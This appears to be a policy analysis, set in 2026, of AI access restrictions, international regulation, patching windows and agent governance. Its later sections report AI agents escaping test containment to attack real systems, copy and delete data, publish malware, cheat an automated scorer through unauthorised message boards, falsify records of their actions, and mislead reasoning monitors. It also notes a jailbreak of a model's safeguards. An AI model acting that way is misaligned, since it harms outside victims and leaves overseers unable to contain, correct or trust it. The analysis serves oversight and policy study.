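Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch. The answer determines whether the AI Office can conduct something like the American pre-release review or must wait until Europeans are using a model.

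### Why the Union wants stricter duties and earlier access

In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that models with strong cyber capabilities must be safe and that "Europeans must have access to use them." American critics might see a contradiction in a government that regulates a product heavily and objects when it cannot get access.

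Europe's demands for safety duties and early access are consistent because Europe cannot avoid the risk by refusing the model. An attacker anywhere could use it against a European power grid, and the grid's operator may need the same model to find the weak points first. Safety duties make it less likely that the developer lets an attacker use the model, and early access gives the operator time to make repairs.

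The AI Act helps much more with inspecting a model than with using one. Before the Commission's new powers began in August, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier suggested they would solve the problem of Mythos, saying "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access to the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But a power to evaluate a model's risks does not obviously entitle a hospital, or even the EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use the model to find security flaws. The Commission's most severe penalty, removing a model from the market, would make access worse, and it would not threaten a company that has not offered the model in Europe.

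ENISA's experience shows how little the law helped. Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos in early June, but the two still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American ban then interrupted the process. By September, about three months after the offer, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes. Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not receive it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

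The Commission plans to make this less haphazard with a "Blueprint for structured access", due by the end of 2026. It will suggest criteria for choosing European users, such as critical infrastructure operators and researchers, and security conditions they should meet. It will also set out what the EU should do if a company or foreign government withdraws access. The Commission may also explore joint purchasing by member states, which could give small countries more bargaining power. The Blueprint will impose no new obligations on developers. It could make sales to Europe easier to approve, but the US government could still refuse.

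Pressing harder could strain relations with the United States. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests" (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The administration had already criticised the EU's digital rules, and Brussels had just announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

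### The investigations and the research exemption

The AI Office's first major test concerns models that escaped before release. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

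*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Officials also want to know whether the models breached any EU-based organisations.

The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents, because they happened during testing. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how that limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI's agents plainly affected real systems at Hugging Face, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the break-in.

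The developer's duty to assess and reduce risks gives the Commission a better argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act already places at least one duty on companies before release, which is to tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will rank among the most advanced. It would be odd to require that notice but ignore how the company contains the model.

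If the exemption does cover escapes, developers would face weaker European rules when a model is least tested and its safeguards may be switched off. Lawmakers could close that gap by amending the Act. An amendment limited to harm to outside systems would still let researchers run dangerous tests that stayed contained.

### Britain's reliance on goodwill

Britain took almost the opposite approach. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested models before release through voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute's lack of power had been an advantage. Bertuzzi reported that leading developers preferred to work with the British testers because they were not regulators,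 so a company could reveal a weakness without giving evidence to an agency that might fine it.

The institute's access also depended on the White House, as it learned in September. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. A senior American official confirmed the policy, explaining that "they're American companies" and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

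This applies the argument for a head start to a close ally. The argument would be reasonable if British testers were likely to leak the model or use it to attack American networks. But delaying them also leaves American users somewhat less protected, because British testers might find something the first experts missed, as Amazon's experts apparently did with Fable 5.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal restored Britain's access, but another request could end it again. A British law requiring developers to provide models would strengthen the institute's position, but it might also make companies as wary of British testers as they are of the AI Office. The law would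 not settle what a developer should do if Washington told it to wait.

### Germany's new institute

On 8 June, four days before the American ban, Germany decided to found its own AI security institute. The decision followed a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026). The institute is supposed to assess AI risks, review laws for use in a crisis and exchange information with other states (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

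Germany's AI safety institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), though Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were also competing to host it. More important matters were also unsettled, including what happens when its researchers find a serious danger. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for making it a state-owned private limited company, partly because of pay and flexibility, which matter because the institute will compete with AI companies for the same researchers.

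Unlike Britain, Germany is subject to the AI Act, so its institute could supply expertise to the AI Office. The Commission says most leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU, and it wants to set up a European evaluation capacity in 2027 that draws on national expertise. That would help the understaffed AI Office, but if developers came to assume that whatever they showed the German institute would reach Brussels, the institute might lose the advantage that Britain's had.

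### China's open models and closed market

China is in no position to negotiate for early access to American models. Its developers instead release their models' weights for anyone to download, which has won them users abroad. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face by June, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, according to RUSI. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

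Publishing weights suits a company that is short of chips, because users supply their own computing power. It also reassures foreign customers, who can run the model without sending data to China. The developer earns little from a download, but engineers who have built products on one version of Qwen have a reason to choose the next. Companies such as Huawei can sell the hardware and cloud services needed to run the models.

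A government left off an American access list can wait for open models to catch up instead of lobbying. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, roughly matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Commission's July plan tells European organisations to start using available AI, including open-source models, to find flaws, and does not limit them to European models.

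At home, China controls access much more tightly. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These rules mainly cover political content and social stability, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies offering public services were to build on models registered with the authorities, which in practice kept most foreign models out. American developers also refuse Chinese customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in 2025.

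The Interim Measures do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they do not prevent those developers from publishing weights for foreign users. But Beijing also keeps a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation. It could place similar controls on weights if it decided they were too valuable or dangerous to give away. Foreign users would keep the copies they had but would stop receiving better ones. A country that switches from American to Chinese models therefore avoids a sudden shutdown but still depends on Beijing to allow the export of better models.

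### Chips as a second gate

Washington can also limit foreign AI without restricting any model, by controlling sales of advanced chips to China. It introduced these controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They also affect the use of open models, because anyone who downloads a large one needs chips to serve many users. The Commerce Department has applied some of the controls through is-informed letters to Nvidia, a method it later used with Anthropic.

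In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have given 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and limited most other countries. Some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, were outside the favoured group. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models, though not open ones. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. In June 2026, it acted by letter to bar even the 18 favoured allies from two models.

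Trump has treated chips partly as a bargaining tool. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That year, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The House version had no such requirement, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.

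Europe's plan for its own frontier models also depends on chips. The Commission wants to train them in large new data centres called AI gigafactories, which will probably need processors from Nvidia or another American designer. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said during July's debate that Europe's dependency "is not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they run on. A European model would protect its users from another letter like the one Anthropic received, but Washington could still restrict the chips needed to train the next one.

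## Does restricting access reduce harm?

In September, American officials wanted British testers to wait for new models so that the United States could secure its own systems first. They assumed that a delay makes somebody safer. Whether it does is the main factual disagreement between those who would restrict access and those who would widen it. A delay helps only if defenders use the time to find flaws and get repairs installed, attackers don't have another model that is nearly as good, and the organisations with early access don't leak the model or the flaws they have found with it.

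Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best test case so far, because the company limited it to a chosen group for about nine weeks before selling a related model, Fable 5, to the public.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month or so. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is the clearest success because it counts repairs. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the partners as a group had fixed, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 remained.

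Repairs are better documented for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scans these projects and reports flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count on 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, the company's dashboard listed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported flaws without a known fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

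The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Nobody had independently checked 3,225 of the reports before Anthropic sent them, so some may be false alarms. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes in September when its dashboard showed 421. But Anthropic thinks it misses some fixes because maintainers do not always announce them.

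Volunteers are slow mainly because a person has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. In May the company said serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported. The average presumably covers only the patched bugs.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that many defenders do not need the restricted model, which weakens the complaint that a short delay leaves them helpless. It also weakens the case for the delay, because it suggests that finding flaws was not what held defenders back. If so, a few more weeks of exclusive access would do little for a volunteer who already has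 too many reports.

Executive Order 14409 created a government clearinghouse for software flaws to help with this backlog. It opened in mid-July as Gold Eagle, and a month later Cybersecurity Dive reported that its value was still unclear. Reports go to a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said had too few analysts for a programme of this size. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* adds that the programme will work only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. No count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix appears to be public, so it is not yet evidence that the government uses a head start well.

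### From a repair to a protected system

A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't track installation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how long installation takes. The company identified 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to be using in the first half of the year. About 30% had been public for more than a year, which suggests that many owners had still not updated their systems. Attackers were already using another 23% on or before the day the flaws were made public, when few users could have had a patch to install.

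Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from the publication of a flaw to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

Governments can order some organizations to patch quickly. In October, CISA gave federal agencies a few days to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, because hackers were already exploiting them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). But such orders don't bind private organizations such as clinics, and a deadline doesn't show how quickly agencies complied. The number of patches is also growing. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, up from 206 in June (CyberScoop, 2026). IT departments that test updates before installing them may take longer to install this many.

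So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has helped find. Of 1,061 published flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck traced 126 published flaws to Project Glasswing, of which attackers had used one, in the web-publishing software Ghost. It concludes that people have overhyped the danger and that the effect so far is "real but modest".

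These figures are also consistent with the restriction having worked. If defenders fixed the worst flaws before attackers had a model like Mythos, few attacks would follow. The data end in June, when Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days and most of the flaws Anthropic found were still unpublished, so they cannot show what happens once attackers can use such a model freely.

### Whether attackers have a substitute

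Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that this common belief is "just not true". Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that Vidoc Security Lab used public models and got findings consistent with Mythos Preview's. This is limited evidence, because a flaw is easier to find again for someone who knows roughly where to look.

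Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests the opposite, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Two simulated multi-step attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models offer a better comparison. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, according to Anthropic's May update. Anthropic grants that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse at finding the subtlest ones and at turning a flaw into a working attack. If so, restricting Mythos limited people's ability to build attacks much more than their ability to find flaws.

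OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests within weeks. But OpenAI can refuse requests and close accounts, so a criminal would often prefer an open-weight model. The most useful measurement of how far open-weight models lag is the British institute's estimate of four to seven months, based on the cyber skills of two Chinese models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI also compared one of the two, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with other models. CAISI's ranking combined cybersecurity with mathematics, science and other subjects, so it measures hacking ability less directly.

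Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the British figure of a four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, forecast that many other developers would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. That forecast includes closed models, so open ones could take longer. The British figure is a measurement, while Anthropic's is a guess by an interested party, but the measurement concerns earlier models, and Mythos may have been an unusually large step.

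Testers could check this by running each new open-weight model through the two simulated attacks that Mythos Preview completed. An average score across many cyber tasks would be less informative, because a model can do well on dozens of small exercises and still fail to combine the same skills in a full attack.

### Leaks from the trusted group

A restriction can fail even if no rival catches up, because outsiders may get hold of the model or of what its users have learned.

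Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to offer the public much of Mythos' ability without its most dangerous uses. Forrest (2026) explains in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that when a request went beyond the permitted uses, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, or left it unanswered. In its 2 June post, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 a week later, and reports of a way around the model's safeguards followed within days.

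That weakness concerns a model sold to the public, so it is more relevant to the main alternative to restriction, which is to give everyone the model with safeguards. If those safeguards fail within days, a list of approved users is more attractive. The weakness is little evidence of how carefully a bank or power company guards its access to Mythos.

Public sale can also let in customers the developer has banned, as Moonshot AI's alleged distillation of Fable 5 suggests. A developer can watch 200 vetted partners much more closely than millions of ordinary accounts.

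Even so, the risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. In June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its original 50 or so. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add 70, partly on security grounds. If, for illustration, each partner has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access during a preview, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Anthropic could close a stolen account once it noticed, so such a leak might do limited damage. Stolen weights could not be recovered, but a partner that uses the model on someone else's servers does not hold the weights.

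A list of the flaws that Mythos finds may be easier to steal than the model, and a thief who had the list would not need Mythos. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports from this process. It says it lacks the capacity to report the rest faster. Gold Eagle has the same problem because its database will hold unpatched flaws from many sources. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

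### What 14, 30 and 90 days would buy

While drafting the June order, officials and industry considered windows of 14, 30 and 90 days. How much protection each would give depends on how quickly defenders patch. Suppose they patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. The 60 days is an assumption, not a measured rate. After *t* days, the protected share is

1 − 2^(−*t*/60)

which gives about 15% after 14 days, 29% after 30 days and 65% after 90 days.

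Defenders would keep patching after the release, so the benefit of delaying it is the reduction in how long systems are exposed. With no delay, systems would stay vulnerable for an average of about 87 days after attackers got the model. With a 30-day head start for defenders, the average would fall to about 61 days, counting systems already patched as zero.

The next table compares different patching rates. Its last two columns show the most any restriction could achieve if an open-weight equivalent appeared after about four or seven months.

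| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days | 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 50% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| 60 days | 15% | 29% | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| 120 days | 8% | 16% | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 260 days | 4% | 8% | 21% | 27% | 43% |

The 260-day row comes from Anthropic's open-source counts. Maintainers had 1,499 reported flaws outstanding on 22 May and released 532 known fixes by 2 November. Even if all of those fixes were for flaws outstanding in May, maintainers would have repaired only 35% of them in 164 days, which works out to half in about 260 days. Unannounced fixes would make the true rate somewhat faster, but this estimate covers only writing the fixes, and installing them takes longer.

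The result of this calculation depends only on the ratio of the delay to the time defenders take to patch half of all systems. A 30-day delay protects half of all systems if defenders take 30 days to patch half, and so does a 60-day delay if they take 60. Engineers who help hospitals install updates can therefore protect as many systems as a longer delay would, without keeping the model from anyone.

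Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get an equally good one elsewhere. Under the 60-day assumption, if open-weight models lag by four months, a year-long restriction protects 75% of systems, the same share as a four-month one. If attackers got an equally good model after 20 days, a 90-day restriction would protect 21% of systems instead of 65%.

The simple formula also overstates the benefit of short delays, because it assumes that patches are ready on the first day. If each fix takes two weeks to write, a 14-day delay protects nobody, a 30-day delay protects 17% and a 90-day delay protects 58%. The software industry allows more time than the June order does. People who find a flaw customarily wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update. The formula overstates the benefit of long delays too, because some owners never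 update.

### Short delays and lasting restrictions

A delay of a month or so probably helps most when the organisation with early access controls the software and can update its users automatically, as Mozilla can with Firefox. It helps much less when a volunteer has to write the fix and thousands of separate owners have to install it. Officials could get more from the 30 days by choosing partners with this in mind. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the list includes the organisations whose fixes would protect the most people.

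Researchers could settle much of the argument about short delays by tracking a sample of flaws found during a preview. For each flaw, they would need the date of the fix, the share of systems updated each week, and the date of the first attack. If most systems were patched before attacks began, the delay was long enough. If attacks began soon after the model's release, while most systems were still unpatched, the delay was too short or defenders didn't use it well. If attackers were already using the flaws before the release, they had a substitute for the model or found the flaws by older methods. Anthropic and its partners hold some of these records, and Gold Eagle could collect the rest. In August, Moussouris urged the government to set a baseline, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

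A lasting restriction is harder to defend on these grounds. Under the 60-day assumption, the first 30 days protect 29% of systems, while days 91 to 120 add only about 10 percentage points. Defenders not on the list go without the model the whole time, and Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If open-weight models continue to catch up within four to seven months, a restriction aimed at hacking would also lose most of its effect in less than a year.

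The case for a lasting restriction is stronger where the lag is long or where defenders cannot install a repair, as with a biological weapon. For hacking, the case depends on which models attackers use. Investigators who examine a break-in can sometimes recover the attackers' tools and account records, and could publish which models they find. If criminals mostly rely on downloaded models, keeping a closed one from the public does little to stop them. If they steal logins for closed models even though they could download a free one instead, the closed models probably still give them something worth withholding.

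## Can rules on release govern agents?

Delaying a model's release helps only if the danger begins when outsiders get access to it. In 2026, models at several American developers broke into other organisations' computers while still being tested. Restricting access to approved customers could not have prevented these break-ins, because no customers were involved.

### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,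 2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They assumed it would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

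Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not released. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents sent their first message on the evening of 8 July, the day before that model's public launch.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

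| Model | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal model unreleased; Sol moving from preview to general release | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Pre-release evaluation | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release evaluation | It attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
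| Anthropic's internal research model | Unreleased | It broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version, still in development | It broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. METR, a research group that took part in the OpenAI investigation, has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

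### What remains disputed

In July Anthropic considered the cases closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also believes that properly isolated test systems would have prevented all four incidents. Both explanations can be right, but better isolation would not make a reckless model safe to use once it has a legitimate internet connection. METR has agreed to investigate these cases too.

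The main dispute about OpenAI is how much outsiders still don't know. Wijk and colleagues studied mostly one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's planned repairs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but refused to describe all the incidents in detail.

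The American pre-release review, which tests only hacking ability, would probably not have prevented any of these break-ins. Anthropic's own pre-release audits did not reveal a risk of misbehaviour this severe, and the company took about seven months to discover the January incident.

More government testing could add to the risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

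A released model may also have stronger safeguards than the same model in a laboratory, where testers often switch them off. Anthropic found that the filters on the public version of Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A rule that applies only from release therefore doesn't cover the period when safeguards are most likely to be off.

### Stronger models kept inside the companies

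That period could become much longer. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer thought they could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

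The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. But an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, so at least one company had a very strong model in private use.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would comply with every rule on release. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this view. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. In August it had also promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

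A strict release rule can make internal use of a model more attractive if no rule covers that use. A review delays sales, but the developer can keep using the model, including for automated AI research. If the model made that research 20% faster, the developer would gain the equivalent of 12 extra days of progress on its next model during a 60-day review. If officials blocked the release, the developer's best remaining option might be to use more copies of the model to develop a successor. The block would then protect the public from misuse by customers but leave it more exposed to accidents in the laboratory.

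Developers also need revenue to pay for computing, so a 30-day wait is unlikely to make them give up a product. But a company can earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the leading companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer could buy a promising drug molecule, for example, without sending the model a request. Executive Order 14409 does not define a release, so it is unclear whether this would count as one.

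No public evidence shows that government reviews have led a developer to hold back a model. The employees in Mills's account were worried about safety. Developers would have a stronger incentive to hold models back if reviews became mandatory, or took so long that a model was nearly out of date when customers received it.

A rule on internal use would remove some of this incentive. The September accord's promise of internal controls is voluntary, and the SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before internal deployment, is still a draft. Even those tests may come too late, since OpenAI's agents had, as Greenblatt notes, been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A rule could instead apply from the first time a developer lets a sufficiently capable model use tools, whether in training, testing or ordinary work.

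### One agent, two sensitive systems

For customers' agents, a release rule comes too early rather than too late. Reviewers can test a model before release, but they cannot know which logins a customer will later give it.

Consider a company with 400 employees that wants an agent to run its monthly payroll and maintain its payroll software. One agent with both jobs could change the program that calculates wages and then pay out the result. Accountants have long divided such duties between people, and the company could divide them between two agents. A rule for agents might lead it to set limits like these:

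| Subject of the rule | Payroll agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and tools | Reads hours and salaries and prepares payments, but cannot change bank details | Edits a copy of the code, without real salary data or passwords |
| Copies and duration | One copy, whose access ends on payday | Up to five copies, including subagents, for eight hours each |
| Logs | The bank and the payroll database record every action | The code repository records every change and download |
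| Identity | Its own login, with the payroll manager as the responsible person | A separate login for each copy, with a named programmer responsible |
| Incident reports | Any attempt to open records outside payroll | Any attempt to reach another system or an unapproved agent |
| Human approval | The manager releases the payments | A programmer approves each change before it goes live |

Limiting permissions is difficult because an agent can use a tool for more than its intended purpose. OpenAI's agents communicated through an internal store of software packages, which required only minimal permission to install packages, and a coding agent will often need that permission. The company therefore has to consider what each tool lets an agent reach indirectly, as well as what the tool is for.

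Limits on how many copies of an agent can run, and for how long, give people a chance to notice a mistake before it spreads. Anthropic's models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs that led to break-ins. OpenAI's agents cooperated to reach goals that none could have reached alone. But a fixed legal maximum would be crude, because fifty agents that sort invoices may be safer than one that can move money. The law could instead require each company to set a limit, justify it and count subagents towards it.

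Agents should not be able to write or edit the logs that people use to check them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, though the tests were small. A bank's record of a payment is therefore better evidence than an agent's description of it. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that monitors that read this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated.

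If the payroll agent borrowed the manager's login, an investigator might not be able to tell which of them had made a payment. A separate login solves that problem and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the manager. It does not stop an agent from stealing somebody else's login, as happened at Hugging Face. Passwords that expire when a task ends would at least limit how long a stolen one works.

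### Standards for agents

American standards bodies have begun work on several of these controls, but the results so far are voluntary. The AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST supports common technical protocols for agents and research on their security and identity. CAISI asked for advice on agent security early in 2026 and planned meetings with people from finance, health care and education. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also published a concept paper on how software agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. NIST staff have since continued that work in a series of posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

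The most direct response to the summer's break-ins was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA with contributions from the renamed CAISI. Its ten practices include monitoring agents, securing the monitors, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting. Under the guidance, developers should also tell affected parties and the government about incidents and share information publicly. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

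The three agencies define a control incident as a significant action, taken without instruction, that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody is hurt. If the company had restricted its payroll agent to pay records, the agent could cause a control incident by opening employees' disciplinary files.

A forged email that tricked the agent into changing an employee's bank details would not qualify, because the definition excludes actions directed by an attacker. The employee would still lose a month's pay, so a legal duty to report should cover these actions too. NIST (2026) has separately published a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December.

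Ariel Parnes argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a serious weakness, because a voluntary practice gives the next company in Hugging Face's position no right to hear from the developer whose agents attacked it.

Human approval works best when it is limited to a few important steps. A manager who had to approve each of 400 payslips would probably stop reading them. Ordinary software could instead pick out payments that differ sharply from the previous month's for the manager to check. The agent should not choose which payments the manager sees, since it might leave out its own mistakes.

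### Who answers for an agent's acts

If a company's payroll agent pays everyone twice, the company can try to recover the money from its staff or make a claim under its contract with the developer. A coding agent that breaks into a stranger's server is a harder case, because the victim has no contract with anyone involved.

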